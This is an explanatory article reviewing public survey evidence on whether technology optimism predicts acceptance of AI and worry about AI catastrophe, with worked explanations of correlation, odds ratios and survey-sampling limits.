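# Technology optimism and worry about AI catastrophe: what public surveys show

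## What is being linked, and how the strength of a link is measured

Technology optimism is the general belief that science and technology make the world, or one's own life, better. People who hold it also tend to judge artificial intelligence (AI) favourably. This does not necessarily mean that they worry less about AI escaping human control or killing everyone, and few surveys measure both optimism and this worry in the same people. The question is how far apart two people's answers about AI ending humanity would be if they matched in age, education, income and politics, and differed only in how much good they expect from technology.

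For *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) used a database of about 1,800 questions about AI from 218 studies conducted between 2014 and 2023. They warn that results depend heavily on wording, sampling and timing. A link between two attitudes is more sensitive to wording than a single percentage is, because it depends on how two questions are worded.

### Technology optimism and its neighbours

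Researchers infer optimism about technology from answers to survey questions. In the World Values Survey (2024), respondents rate whether science and technology have left the world better or worse off, from 1 ("a lot worse off") to 10 ("a lot better off"). The question does not mention AI, which makes it usable here. However, it covers only effects so far, and someone who is grateful for antibiotics can still expect the next invention to go badly. Techno-skepticism is roughly the opposite belief, that technology does more harm than good or moves too fast.

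Several other attitudes resemble technology optimism and are sometimes used in its place. One is interest in technology, which psychologists measure with the affinity for technology interaction (ATI) scale. People rate, for example, how much they like trying out the functions of new technical systems. Interest differs from optimism, because a person can love taking gadgets apart and still believe that smartphones have done great harm.

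Using AI is also different from being optimistic about technology. In Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 173* (2025), US adults estimated how often they interact with AI, from "almost constantly" to "less often". An office worker whose employer requires AI will report frequent use whatever they think of it. Trust in technology firms is another related but separate attitude. In Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 152* (2025), respondents rated their confidence in US companies "to develop and use artificial intelligence (AI) responsibly", and someone enthusiastic about science may have very little of that confidence.

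Optimism about AI is the attitude closest to optimism about technology. In 2023 Mansell, Beyer and colleagues, in *Political Preferences and Support for Artificial Intelligence*, gave Toronto residents the statement "In general, I am optimistic about", ending at random in "the future", "technology" or "artificial intelligence". Respondents further to the political right were more optimistic about AI, but no more optimistic about technology. This is decent evidence that the two attitudes are distinct, but each person saw only one ending, so the survey cannot show how often the same person holds both.

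Mansell and colleagues also call technology optimism measures "tautological" as explanations of support for AI, because they explain liking one technology by liking technologies. This problem is known as construct overlap, meaning that two questions may correlate because they partly measure the same attitude. The objection is strongest when the outcome is approval of AI. It is weaker when the outcome is extinction, because believing that technology has improved life does not entail any view on whether AI will kill everyone. A link between technology optimism and beliefs about catastrophe would therefore be more informative than a link with approval, and there is less reason to assume it exists.

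### Acceptance, everyday harms and catastrophe

AI acceptance means a favourable judgement of AI. In *Conditional Values*, Flanders and Nungsari (2026) study a World Values Survey question on whether AI is good or bad for humanity, and separate that judgement from willingness to use an AI product. Other surveys ask about policy. In a 2018 survey of 2,000 US adults, 41% supported developing AI and 22% opposed it (Zhang and Dafoe, *Topline questionnaire*).

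Catastrophic AI risk means the risk of human extinction or of humanity permanently losing control over AI. Everyday AI harms are harms short of catastrophe. Pew's August 2024 survey (Wave 152) measured concern about job loss, biased decisions, inaccurate information, impersonation and misuse of personal data, each on a five-point scale. *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (2025) reports a US survey in which respondents used a seven-point scale to rate their concern about outcomes such as over-policing driven by predictive algorithms. A separate question in that survey measured support for further AI development.

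Some questions straddle these categories. Pew asked how likely AI is to "cause major harm to humans" within 20 years, and respondents may have been thinking of unemployment, car crashes or extinction. Zhang and Dafoe asked how advanced machine intelligence would turn out for humanity in the long run. About 12% chose the worst answer, "Extremely bad, possibly human extinction", but we can't tell how many of them had extinction in mind. A correlation between technology optimism and answers to either question is therefore weak evidence of a link with worry about catastrophe in particular.

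Questions that make people weigh AI's benefits against its risks can also mislead. Pew's standard question has people choose between being more excited than concerned about AI, more concerned than excited, or equally both. In June 2025 (Wave 173), Pew also had people rate AI's benefits for society and, separately, its risks. Someone can consistently rate both "very high" if they believe AI could cure diseases and could also kill us. If that person has to give a single answer on whether AI is good or bad, we learn little from the answer about how dangerous they think AI could be.

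### Likelihood, worry and priority

Questions that are clearly about extinction can still differ in whether they ask respondents how likely it is, how much it worries them, or how much effort should go into preventing it. Dreksler and colleagues make the general point that what people think about something differs from how they feel about it, and that neither translates directly into what they do.

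The gap between supporting action on AI risk and worrying about AI appears within single samples. In June 2023 Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, polled 2,407 US adults about a statement from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. An estimated 59% of the public agreed. The median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 15%, but the most common answer was only about 1%. And 68% worried at most "only a little bit" about AI's negative effects in their daily lives (a question about all negative effects, not just extinction). These answers are compatible, because someone can think even a 1% chance of extinction justifies precautions without worrying about it day to day.

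Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, asked both kinds of question of people attending a Harvard talk on the extinction threat from AI. Before the talk, the median attendee's estimate of the probability of extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, was in the 40–60% band, assuming AI companies proceed largely unimpeded, and 93% agreed with the global-priority statement. The median probability was more than three times that of the 2023 public, whereas agreement on priority was already a majority among the public and close to its maximum in this audience. When nearly everyone agrees with a priority statement, the answers can differ little between optimists and pessimists.

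Zhang and Dafoe's respondents considered a scenario in which failures of critical AI systems could kill a tenth or more of humanity. Of those who saw it, 74% said it was very or somewhat important for companies and governments to manage the problem carefully, but only 41% gave it more than a 60% chance of affecting large numbers of people worldwide within ten years. (Affecting large numbers is also a much lower bar than killing a tenth of them.)

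Perceived risk can also differ from expectation. In *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), 1,100 people rated statements about AI in ten years for expectancy and risk, with positive scores meaning high and negative scores meaning low. "Destroys humanity" scored −20% for expectancy and +42% for risk, while "Can no longer be controlled by humans" scored +18% and +57%. On average, these respondents expected loss of control but not destruction, though they rated both as risky. Combining the two outcomes into one catastrophe score would hide this difference in expectation.

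The informal term P(doom) is also used inconsistently. Strictly, it means the probability a person gives to an AI catastrophe, as in the Rethink Priorities question. *P(doom) versus AI optimism* uses it more loosely, for extremely negative attitudes and the belief that AI will take over the world, but agreeing with a statement about takeover does not show how likely a person thinks it is.

Recent polls mostly measure worry. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of Americans were concerned about a potential AI threat to human survival, while 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies, a policy people can support for everyday reasons alone. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* put concern at 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives in September 2026, compared with 42% and 45% in 2023.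 A researcher would have found almost no link between ideology and concern in 2023 but a sizeable one in 2026, so the strength of a link can depend on when a survey was done as well as how its questions were worded.

### Putting a number on a link

A predictor is a variable statistically associated with an answer, whether or not it causes that answer. Optimism about technology may make people less worried about AI, dislike of AI may make them less optimistic about technology, or something else may influence both.

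The simplest measure of a link is the correlation, r, a number from −1 to 1 that describes how closely two sets of answers follow a straight line. A negative r between technology optimism and worry means more optimistic people tend to worry less. Squaring r gives the variance explained, the share of the variation in one set of answers that the other accounts for.

A standardised coefficient is the expected change in the answer, in standard deviations, when the predictor rises by one standard deviation (a measure of how widely people spread around the average). If the model contains no other predictors, the coefficient equals r. If it also includes predictors such as age and education, the coefficient is an adjusted association, meaning the link that remains when those are held constant. Mansell and colleagues found a standardised coefficient of 0.039 between right-wing orientation and support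 for using AI. With 4,589 respondents, this link was statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce it, but it was still tiny. The whole model, including controls, explained about 8% of the variance in support.

Controlling for another variable can remove the link a researcher wants to measure. If technology optimists fear AI less because they are optimistic about AI, holding optimism about AI constant would erase that link. Two studies with different control variables may report different coefficients even though their findings are compatible.

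When an outcome has only two values, such as concerned or not, researchers often report an odds ratio. The odds of being concerned are the number of people concerned divided by the number not concerned, and the odds ratio compares those odds between groups, or between people one step apart on a scale. A value of 1 means no link. An odds ratio of 0.9 per point on a ten-point scale is easy to underestimate, because it compounds to 0.39 over the nine steps from bottom to top. The same odds ratio can also correspond to very different gaps in percentage points. With an odds ratio of 0.5, if 50% of one group is concerned, 33% of the other is, but if 5% of the first group is concerned, 2.6% of the other is.

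An average marginal effect avoids this problem. It is the average change across respondents, in percentage points, in the predicted probability of an answer when the predictor rises by a given amount. Flanders and Nungsari use average marginal effects to convert their models' odds into probabilities.

What does a correlation look like among actual people? Suppose that technology optimism and worry about AI catastrophe both follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, that together they form the standard two-variable version of it, and that they correlate at r. Split the public at the median on each, into a more and a less optimistic half and a more and a less worried half. The share of the more optimistic half who also fall in the more worried half is then

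1/2 + arcsin(r)/π.

The formula comes from geometry. Measured in standard deviations, worry equals r times optimism plus √(1 − r²) times a component unrelated to optimism. With optimism on the horizontal axis and the unrelated component on the vertical axis, the public forms a round cloud, equally dense in every direction from the centre. The more optimistic half lies to the right of a vertical line through the centre, and the more worried half lies to one side of another line through the centre, tilted according to r. The people in both halves fill a wedge of 90 degrees plus arcsin(r), out of the 180 degrees that the optimists occupy. At r = −0.30, arcsin(r) is about −17.5 degrees, so the wedge is 72.5 degrees and contains 40% of the optimists.

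| Correlation (r) | More optimistic half: share who are more worried | Less optimistic half: share who are more worried | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.10 | 47% | 53% | 1% |
| −0.30 | 40% | 60% | 9% |
| −0.50 | 33% | 67% | 25% |

A correlation of −0.30 is respectable by the standards of attitude research, but it would still leave two in five optimists among the more worried half of the public. The same link can sound strong when expressed as an odds ratio of about 0.45 and weak when expressed as 9% of variance explained. At −0.10, guessing a person's worry from their view of technology would be barely more accurate than tossing a coin.

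### Who answers

In a probability sample, every member of the population has a known chance of selection. Pew recruits its panel by drawing home addresses at random, and it offers a telephone version of its questionnaires. Rethink Priorities recruited from Prolific, an opt-in panel, whose members signed up themselves. To correct for the resulting imbalance, it modeled how answers varied with age, sex, race, income, education, party and state, then reweighted the model's predictions to match the US population. This method works well for the traits it includes. It cannot estimate the views of people who are almost never online, and it does not correct for enthusiasm about technology, which is a problem when technology optimism is the variable of interest.

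Unrepresentative samples often distort percentages more than correlations. Mansell and colleagues relied on unpaid volunteers, about 52% of whom reported voting Liberal in an election where the party took 33% nationally. Toronto leans Liberal, but the volunteers still did not represent Canada as a whole. A correlation will usually look weaker than it is when the sample leaves out one end of an attitude. For example, if nearly everyone who answers is comfortable with technology, optimism varies too little to show clearly how worry changes with it. Vague or careless answers also make the link look weaker.

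Sample size also matters. With 1,000 respondents, the margin of error on a correlation near zero is about ±0.06, small enough to distinguish −0.10 from zero. Kestin and Soares had 89 people who completed both of their surveys. With a sample that small, the margin is about ±0.2, so a true correlation of −0.10 could easily come out positive.

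## Surveys across many countries

In most countries studied, people who think well of science and technology are more likely to think well of AI. The broadest evidence comes from Flanders and Nungsari, who analysed provisional data from the eighth wave of the World Values Survey, which began in January 2024. The data cover 40,960 people in 24 countries, including Sweden, Japan, Nigeria and Bangladesh.

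Q118 is the survey's ten-point question on whether science and technology have left the world worse or better off. An earlier questionnaire, whose items appear in *Cultural Fidelity in Large-Language Models* (2024), also included statements such as "We depend too much on science and not enough on faith". Agreeing with that statement could reflect religion as much as any view of technology, so Q118 measures views of technology more directly.

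In Q121, respondents say whether AI is good or bad for humanity. Of the 40,960 respondents, 19,389 called it good, 14,414 called it bad, and 4,730 had not heard of AI. Most of the rest did not know or did not answer. After weighting, 57% of the 33,803 who judged AI called it good. Q121 does not mention extinction or loss of control, and it has no middle option for people who think AI is both good and bad.

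### Predicting who calls AI good

Flanders and Nungsari trained a model to predict each person's answer to Q121 from 287 other pieces of information, such as religion, education, trust and email use, but not country. The method, XGBoost, builds a long series of small decision trees. Each tree sorts people by their answers (for example, whether they rated science and technology above 7) and raises or lowers their predicted chance of calling AI good. Each new tree corrects errors in the earlier trees' predictions. The researchers trained the model on 64% of the respondents, checked it on 16% during training, and tested it on the remaining 20%. They did this three times, with a different random split each time.

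The model's accuracy, measured as the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC), was 0.769. This means that if one person who called AI good and one who called it bad were picked at random, the model would give the higher score to the person who called it good about 77% of the time. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model would score 1.

Q118 was the strongest predictor by a wide margin, but removing it lowered the AUC only to 0.747, or about two more mistakes per 100 pairs. The loss is small because the other answers provide some of the same information. For example, if educated people tend to think better of science, a person's education partly indicates how they would answer Q118. The drop therefore reflects only what Q118 adds to the rest of the questionnaire, and it understates how closely the two attitudes are related. Removing all the questions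 about science and technology lowered the AUC only slightly further, to 0.746.

A pooled result could hide countries where the link is missing, so Flanders and Nungsari fitted separate models for each country, ten times each, and recorded which answers ranked among the ten best predictors. Q118 made the top ten at least once in all 24 countries. One appearance in ten runs is weak evidence, but Q118 appeared in at least half the runs in 20 countries, compared with only five for the runner-up, gender. Most other predictors appeared inconsistently, and two top-ten lists typically shared only about four entries.

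### How much more favourable optimists are

Flanders and Nungsari used a logistic regression to estimate how the odds of calling AI good change with each predictor, because a ranking of predictors doesn't measure how far apart optimists and pessimists are. The regression included Q118 and ten broader measures, among them confidence in institutions, economic and educational resources, and secular reasoning. Each slope is an association adjusted for the other predictors.

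They estimated these slopes separately for 11 profiles, groups of people with similar values and social positions, which they formed without using anyone's answers about AI. In nine of the 11, more optimistic people were clearly more likely to call AI good. The increase ranged from 4.7 percentage points per standard deviation of optimism, among religious traditionalists who are active in many associations, to 16.6 points among secular, socially liberal cosmopolitans. In the profile where optimists and pessimists differed most, people at the 90th percentile of optimism were about 35 points more likely to call AI good than people at the 10th.

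In the remaining two profiles, which make up almost a quarter of respondents, the slope was smaller and too imprecise to show whether there is a link. One profile, about 5% of the sample, consists of people hostile to outsiders. The other is the largest profile, at 18%, and consists of religious people with restrictive views on personal morality, few resources and strong support for redistribution.

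Dividing each slope by the standard deviation of the good-or-bad answer gives an approximate standardised coefficient. A slope of 4.7 points becomes about 0.10, and one of 16.6 points becomes about 0.33. The link between technology optimism and AI acceptance therefore ranges from very weak to moderate, depending on who was surveyed.

This variation is fairly credible because it persisted when Flanders and Nungsari redrew the profiles three other ways. Science optimism was the only one of the 11 measures whose slope differed significantly between profiles every time. The individual figures are less certain, because the analysis was exploratory and the profiles' membership changed considerably from one version to the next.

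### Countries that like AI without high optimism about science

Flanders and Nungsari also sorted the 24 countries into three groups by their populations' values, again without using the answers about AI. The table shows their results and a rough recalculation that counts people who had not heard of AI as not favourable.

| Country group | Called AI good, among those who judged it | The same, counting "not heard of AI" as not favourable | Change per standard deviation of optimism |
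|---|---|---|---|
| Religious-traditional (Bangladesh, Egypt, Indonesia, Morocco) | 65.7% | about 54% | negative, imprecise |
| Mixed (ten countries, including Kenya, Malaysia and Peru) | 57.3% | about 50% | +8.0 points |
| Secular (ten countries, including Canada, Japan, Sweden and the US) | 61.0% | about 57% | +14.3 points |

The religious-traditional group has the lowest average optimism about science and technology but the most favourable average judgement of AI, partly because that second average leaves out people who had not heard of AI. Among people who either judged AI or said they had not heard of it, about 17% in the religious-traditional group had not heard of it, compared with 6% in the secular group. Flanders and Nungsari point to Indonesia and Egypt as countries where the people who judged AI were a select part of the population. If everyone who had not heard of AI is counted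 as not favourable, the secular group moves ahead. This assumption is harsh, since many of those people might like AI if they knew about it, but it shows how much the ranking depends on who is counted.

Even perfectly measured country averages would reveal little about individuals. For example, the average rating of science might be 6 in a country where 66% of people call AI good, and 8 in a country where 61% do. Across the two countries, optimism about science would go with a worse opinion of AI. Yet within each country, people who rate science at 9 could be far more likely to call AI good than people who rate it at 5. Country averages depend on factors that affect the whole population, such as news coverage, government campaigns or hopes of economic growth, and these need not explain why people within a country differ.

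To separate differences within countries from differences between them, Flanders and Nungsari measured each person's optimism relative to their country's average and gave every country its own baseline opinion of AI. Their slopes therefore compare people in the same country. The slope in the religious-traditional group is thus more surprising than the group's high average. Within these countries, more optimistic people were, if anything, slightly less likely to call AI good, with the odds falling by about 16% per standard deviation of optimism. But the estimate is so imprecise that the true slope could be zero or positive. The researchers estimated uncertainty by leaving out one country at a time, and each country is a quarter of this group.

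Another test produced its worst results in the same places. Flanders and Nungsari trained their prediction model on 23 countries and tested it on the one left out. The average AUC was 0.654, but in Bangladesh, Egypt, Indonesia and Morocco it was below 0.55, barely better than chance. Flanders and Nungsari suggest that people there may judge AI on grounds other than faith in technical progress. Differences in translation, or in how people use a ten-point scale, could also explain the results. We should therefore be reluctant to assume that the link found in rich secular countries holds everywhere, but we can't yet say that it is absent from these four.

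### Good for humanity, but dangerous

A person can call AI good for humanity and still fear that it will cause a catastrophe, and someone who answers "bad" may be thinking only of unemployment or surveillance.

*Concern and excitement about AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports a Pew survey of adults in 25 countries. A median of 42% were equally concerned and excited about AI, 34% were more concerned, and 16% were more excited. Concern outweighed excitement in every surveyed country except Israel and South Korea, according to the Economics Observatory's *Who trusts AI*. The World Values Survey covered a different set of countries, but the share who called AI good in that survey, 57%, is so far above 16% that many of these people are presumably at least as concerned as they are excited.

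Some of that concern is about losing control of advanced AI. This was among the most common fears in an international poll by the research firm Public First, and many respondents described scenarios in which AI "takes control" (GZERO Media, 2026). Answers to Q121 do not show which respondents have this fear.

The link with Q121 may tell us little about fear of catastrophe. Suppose technology optimism correlates at 0.3 with calling AI good, which is near the upper end of what Flanders and Nungsari found, and calling AI good correlates at −0.4 with fear of catastrophe, a figure invented for this example. If optimism were related to fear only through the general judgement of AI, the correlation between optimism and fear would be the product of the two, −0.12, which is weak.

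But optimism might also be related to fear in other ways. A technology optimist may take the prospect of extremely powerful AI more seriously than a sceptic who expects it to fizzle out, and so be more afraid of it. Without the assumption of a single route, the correlation between optimism and fear can lie anywhere in the range

ab ± √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)),

where a and b are the two known correlations. With a = 0.3 and b = −0.4, the range runs from −0.99 to +0.75. The extremes are implausible, but even the sign is open. To find out, researchers have to ask the same people about both optimism and catastrophe.

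### Twenty economies before ChatGPT

The link with acceptance is older than the current generation of AI. *Difference in and Influences on Public Opinion About Artificial Intelligence* (Rice and Wu, 2025) uses a telephone survey of 32,330 adults in 20 economies that Pew conducted between December 2019 and March 2020, almost three years before ChatGPT came out. Respondents said whether developments in science had had a mostly positive effect on society, a mostly negative one, or equal amounts of both. They also said whether AI, which the interviewer described as "computer systems designed to imitate human behaviors", had mostly been a good or a bad thing for society. The first question is only about science, so it measures an attitude similar to technology optimism but not identical to it. The AI question has the same limit as Q121.

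Overall, 65% of those who chose an answer called AI good, from 43% in France to 85% in India. Rice and Wu left out the 14% who volunteered "both" or "neither", did not know, or refused to answer. Each step up the three-point science question multiplied the odds of calling AI good by 1.72, with demographics, trust in institutions, other attitudes to science and the economy held constant. Going from the bottom answer to the top multiplied the odds by about 3. If half the people who think science is mostly harmful call AI good, we would expect about 75% of otherwise similar people who think science is mostly beneficial to call AI good.

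Views of science explained more than any other individual characteristic in the study, including trust in institutions. But they accounted for only about 2% of the variation that the other predictors left unexplained, compared with 5% for the economy a person lived in. The full model classified 70% of people correctly, while guessing that everyone would call AI good would have been right about 65% of the time.

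Converting these results to odds ratios per standard deviation makes them roughly comparable with those of Flanders and Nungsari. Rice and Wu's figure is then about 1.4, about the same as for the mixed group in the World Values Survey and well below the 2.1 for the secular group. A three-point question measures less finely than a ten-point one, which would make the link look weaker, so I would not read the difference as evidence that the link has grown since 2020.

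Rice and Wu also ran the analysis within each economy, which avoids the problem with averages. In all 20, people with better opinions of science tended to have better opinions of AI. The link was statistically significant in every economy except Italy, and even there the odds ratio was 1.98, above the average of 1.79. The link was weakest in Malaysia (1.21) and strongest in Sweden (2.46), followed by Canada (2.27) and the United States (2.14).

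This loosely fits the contrast in the World Values Survey, where Sweden, Canada and the United States belong to the secular group and Malaysia to the mixed one. But France (1.49) and the Netherlands (1.55) had weaker links than South Korea (1.76), so secularism or wealth alone can't explain the differences. The Pew survey included none of the four countries in Flanders and Nungsari's religious-traditional group, so its data can't be used to check whether the link fails there.

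India is another case where the national average misleads. It was the most favourable to AI of the 20 economies, but the odds ratio for views of science was only 1.45. Rice and Wu's predictors together also explained less about opinions of AI there than anywhere else, probably in part because so many people agreed.

Wang's 2025 study of public perceptions of AI in 20 countries likewise found that both individual and national characteristics matter, according to Flanders and Nungsari. They also cite *Who Is Skeptical About Scientific Innovation?* (Večkalov, van Stekelenburg and colleagues, 2023), which draws on only two Dutch samples, totalling 614 people. It found that people who described themselves as more spiritual were more sceptical of AI, nanotechnology and human gene editing, and that lower faith in science accounted for part of the pattern. CORDIS's *Why such distrust in science*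 reports Bastiaan Rutjens, one of the researchers, as saying that spirituality, moral concerns and general trust in science usually matter more for scepticism about AI than political ideology and religiosity do.

The Dutch study adds a possible reason for the link. Some people may distrust AI, like gene editing, because it seems to tamper with nature, and aversion to tampering with nature predicted scepticism about all three technologies. Their doubts about AI would then have little to do with anything specific to AI, such as the possibility that it escapes control. But the samples are small and from one country, and a survey taken at one time can't show whether low faith in science causes the scepticism.

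### Robots in the Eurobarometer

Europe has a longer record of such surveys, though it contains less information about technology optimism. The Eurobarometer, the European Union's regular opinion survey, included questions about robots in 2012, 2014 and 2017. *Are robots becoming unpopular?* (Gnambs and Appel, 2019) combined the three rounds, with 80,396 respondents in 27 countries. General attitudes to robots worsened by 0.21 standard deviations over the five years, and comfort with a robot assistant at work fell by 0.30, but comfort with a robot performing surgery rose by 0.09.

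The interviewers had first described robots as machines that help on the factory floor, clean, or search for survivors after disasters. That description prompts people to think about usefulness and injury, not about a machine that resists human control. Gnambs and Appel had no measure of general technology optimism, so their results can't show whether Europeans were becoming less positive about technology as a whole or only about robots.

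Other researchers used the same surveys to look for predictors of acceptance. Turja and Oksanen (2019), in *Robot Acceptance at Work*, found that individual characteristics explained acceptance of robots at work better than national characteristics did, and that people with experience of robots were more accepting. Vu and Lim (2022), in *Effects of country and individual factors on public acceptance of artificial intelligence*, analysed the 2017 round, the first to mention AI. They found that confidence in one's own digital skills and fear of job losses both predicted acceptance of AI and robots, while economic development and innovation had no direct effect. Experience with robots and confidence in digital skills are not measures of technology optimism.

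The Eurobarometer is more useful for measuring how much countries differ. Carradore (2021), in *People's Attitudes Towards the Use of Robots in the Social Services*, examined how comfortable respondents in 2017 would be with a robot providing care and company in old age. Differences between countries accounted for 5.7% of the variation. Gnambs and Appel put the share for general attitudes to robots at about 5%, and in Rice and Wu's data it was just under 7% for opinions of AI. The questions and years differ, but in each case over 90% of the variation was between people in the same country, which national averages don't show.

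A newer Eurobarometer round, *Artificial Intelligence and the future of work* (2025), could support a direct test of the link with acceptance. It covers people's views of how digital technologies affect the economy, society and their quality of life, as well as their views of robots and AI at work. "Digital technologies" are much closer to AI than "science and technology" are, so overlap between the two measures would be a bigger problem than it is with Q118.

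## National surveys of support for AI and fear of AI

Researchers can usually ask each person more about AI in a national survey than in a worldwide one. The main US and Canadian surveys show whether the link between technology optimism and acceptance of AI extends to concern about AI, views on regulation and attitudes to more powerful AI. They also show how much of the link may come from asking people nearly the same thing twice. However, they did not combine a measure of technology optimism with a question about extinction.

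### Fear of robots in 2015

In May 2015, the Chapman Survey of American Fears asked a probability sample of 1,541 US adults how afraid they were of many things, including AI, robots that make their own decisions, robots replacing workers, people trusting AI to do work, and technology that the respondent does not understand.

The sociologist Paul McClure analysed the answers in *“You’re Fired,” Says the Robot*. He counted anyone who was afraid or very afraid of at least one of those five things as a "technophobe", as he explained to Mills (2017) in *Should We Fear Robots?*. By this broad definition, 37% of respondents were technophobes. Grouping people by their whole pattern of answers to the four items about robots and AI puts only about 26% in the "afraid" and "very afraid" groups.

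Four of the five items that define McClure's "technophobe" category are about AI or robots, so the category is not simply the opposite of "technology optimist". Someone who loves vaccines and smartphones but fears automation at work would qualify. Using the category to predict fear of AI would be circular, because it already consists mostly of that fear.

Of the five items, the one about robots that make their own decisions comes closest to describing loss of control, but people barely distinguished it from the other items about robots and AI. Answers to these four items correlated with one another at between 0.68 and 0.85, so those who feared autonomous robots were mostly the same people who feared robots taking jobs. They may have seen a single threat, or they may have given similar answers because the items were listed together and sounded alike.

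Technophobes were also more anxious in general. According to *People afraid of robots much more likely to fear losing their jobs* (2017), a Baylor University press release, they were about three times as likely as others to fear unemployment, and their odds of being unable to stop or control worrying were 95% higher. But McClure says in the release that technophobes are "not simply a subgroup of generally fearful people".

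General fearfulness may explain more of the fear of robots and AI than that remark suggests. Fear of robots and AI correlated at 0.23 with fear of becoming unemployed, but also at 0.25 with fear of loneliness, which has a much less obvious connection to robots. An anxious person is likely to report more fear of almost anything, including technology and AI. This anxiety could partly account for a link between techno-skepticism and worry about AI catastrophe, and controlling for age, sex, education, income and employment would not remove its effect. Together, those five characteristics explained less than 3% of the variation in fear of robots and AI.

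### Technical experience and more powerful AI

Three years later, Zhang and Dafoe (2019) asked 2,000 US adults about both AI and "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that do almost all of today's economically relevant tasks better than the median human. Support for developing high-level machine intelligence was lower (31% in favour and 27% against) than for AI generally (41% and 22%), according to *High-level machine intelligence*, a chapter of their Center for the Governance of AI report.

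Zhang and Dafoe did not measure technology optimism. Their closest measure was technical experience. They asked whether respondents had a degree in computer science or engineering, and whether they had computer science or programming experience. Both questions are poor substitutes, since a programmer can be pessimistic about technology, but they are useful for checking whether a group that likes AI also likes more powerful AI.

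People with programming experience tended to support both AI and high-level machine intelligence. The Center for the Governance of AI's *General attitudes toward AI* reports that 58% of them supported developing AI. In the regressions in the Center's *Appendix C*, which hold age, sex, education, income, politics and religion constant, they were 0.30 standard deviations more supportive of AI than people without such experience, and 0.36 more supportive of high-level machine intelligence. When Zhang and Dafoe compared people who were equally supportive of AI in general, the second gap fell to 0.17, so programmers' greater support for AI in general does not fully explain their greater support for high-level machine intelligence.

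A technical degree added almost nothing to predicted support, with coefficients of 0.05 for AI and close to zero for high-level machine intelligence. People with technical degrees did support AI at a higher rate than average (56%), but the model also included programming experience and college education, which most of them have. The estimates are imprecise because only 195 respondents had technical degrees.

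Graduates of four-year colleges were 0.18 standard deviations more supportive of AI than people with a high school education or less, but no more supportive of high-level machine intelligence. Technology optimists will be relaxed about very powerful AI if their optimism follows the same pattern as programming experience, but not if it follows the same pattern as a college education, however much they like today's AI.

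People can support building a technology without expecting it to be safe. In Zhang and Dafoe's survey, 34% of respondents expected the long-run outcome of high-level machine intelligence to be harmful on balance, including the 12% who chose the answer that mentions extinction. Expected outcomes correlated with support for development at 0.69.

The report gives expected harm only for the public as a whole, so we have to guess what programmers expect. If they had the same expectations as other people with their level of support, they would be about 0.36 × 0.69 = 0.25 standard deviations more favourable about the outcome. But they might not, since some people presumably support developing a technology because they think it is dangerous and want their own country to have it first.

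How soon people expect advanced AI can also affect how much they worry about it. Respondents with a technical degree gave high-level machine intelligence a 69% chance, on average, of arriving by 2068, compared with 81% among everyone else. People can worry less about such a machine because they think it would be safe or because they doubt anyone will build it soon. Only the first reason has much to do with optimism about technology's effects.

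### From techno-skepticism to support for AI

In *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?*, O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues (2022) measured techno-skepticism directly. In spring 2021 they surveyed 425 students finishing a graduate course in AI at Georgia Tech and 3,524 US adults recruited online to match the census on age, gender, ethnicity and region.

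Respondents rated four statements about technology: that new technologies are more about profit than about better lives, that they worry about where technology is leading, that technology "has become dangerous and unmanageable", and that new technologies make them uncomfortable. None mentions AI, and respondents rated them before the survey introduced the subject.

The researchers measured three other values in the same way, with four statements each:

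- individualism, the view that people should look after themselves without interference from society
- egalitarianism, a preference for greater equality between groups
- general risk aversion, a dislike of risk in everyday life

They then fitted a structural equation model, which is a set of regressions estimated together, in which the outcome of one can be a predictor in another. They used demographic characteristics and the four values to predict how much respondents thought AI would benefit them personally and benefit society. They then used the demographic characteristics, values and perceived benefits to predict whether respondents wanted AI to be used, "carefully managed" and "regulated by the government".

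Techno-skepticism can therefore be linked to support for using AI in two ways. Skeptics may expect less benefit, and people who expect less benefit may be less supportive (the indirect path). Skeptics may also be less supportive than other people who expect the same benefit (the direct path). Suppose, measuring everything in standard deviations, that a rise of 1 in techno-skepticism goes with a fall of 0.4 in perceived benefit, and a rise of 1 in perceived benefit goes with a rise of 0.5 in support. The indirect path is then −0.4 × 0.5 = −0.2. If the direct path is also −0.2, the total is −0.4. These figures are invented, but O'Shaughnessy and colleagues did find that, for demographics and values taken together, the direct and indirect paths contributed about equally to support for use.

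As expected, techno-skeptics were less supportive of using AI, and individualists were more supportive. Surprisingly, egalitarians and risk-averse people were also more supportive, although both groups tend to be wary of other new technologies. The result for risk aversion may arise partly because the model holds techno-skepticism constant. Among the public, risk-averse people also tended to be techno-skeptics, but the model's coefficient compares them with less risk-averse people who are equally skeptical of technology.

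The table shows how much of the variation in each answer the model explained with and without the paths from the four values.

| Answer | Full model | Without the four values |
|---|---|---|
| AI will benefit me | 27% | 13% |
| AI will benefit society | 26% | 11% |
| AI should be used | 47% | 46% |
| AI should be carefully managed | 24% | 9% |
| Government should regulate AI | 20% | 8% |

The four values account for about half of what the model explains about perceived benefit and more than half of what it explains about governance. They seem to add almost nothing for use because the reduced model still includes perceived benefit, which already reflects much of the difference between skeptics and others. The table can't show how much techno-skepticism contributes by itself, because the researchers removed all four values at once.

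#### Why perceived benefit predicted use but not governance

People who saw more benefit in AI were much more supportive of using it, but perceived benefit was only weakly related to views on managing or regulating it. Without the paths from perceived benefit, the model still explained 22% of the variation in views on careful management and 19% in views on regulation, almost as much as with them.

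The most likely explanation is that people want governance for opposite reasons. Someone who expects great benefits from AI may want rules that keep it reliable, and someone who expects harm may want rules that hold it back. People's general opinions about government also affect their answers, whatever they think of AI. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues found that views on governance depended more on political orientation and individualism than on perceived benefit.

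Several groups in the survey fit this explanation. Older and more conservative respondents expected less benefit from AI and were less keen on both its use and government regulation. City dwellers, people with higher incomes and people in analytical jobs expected more benefit for themselves and wanted both more use and more regulation. The Georgia Tech students were about half a standard deviation less techno-skeptical than the public. On five-point scales, their support for using AI was 1.17 points higher, but their support for government regulation was almost the same and for careful management 0.28 points higher.

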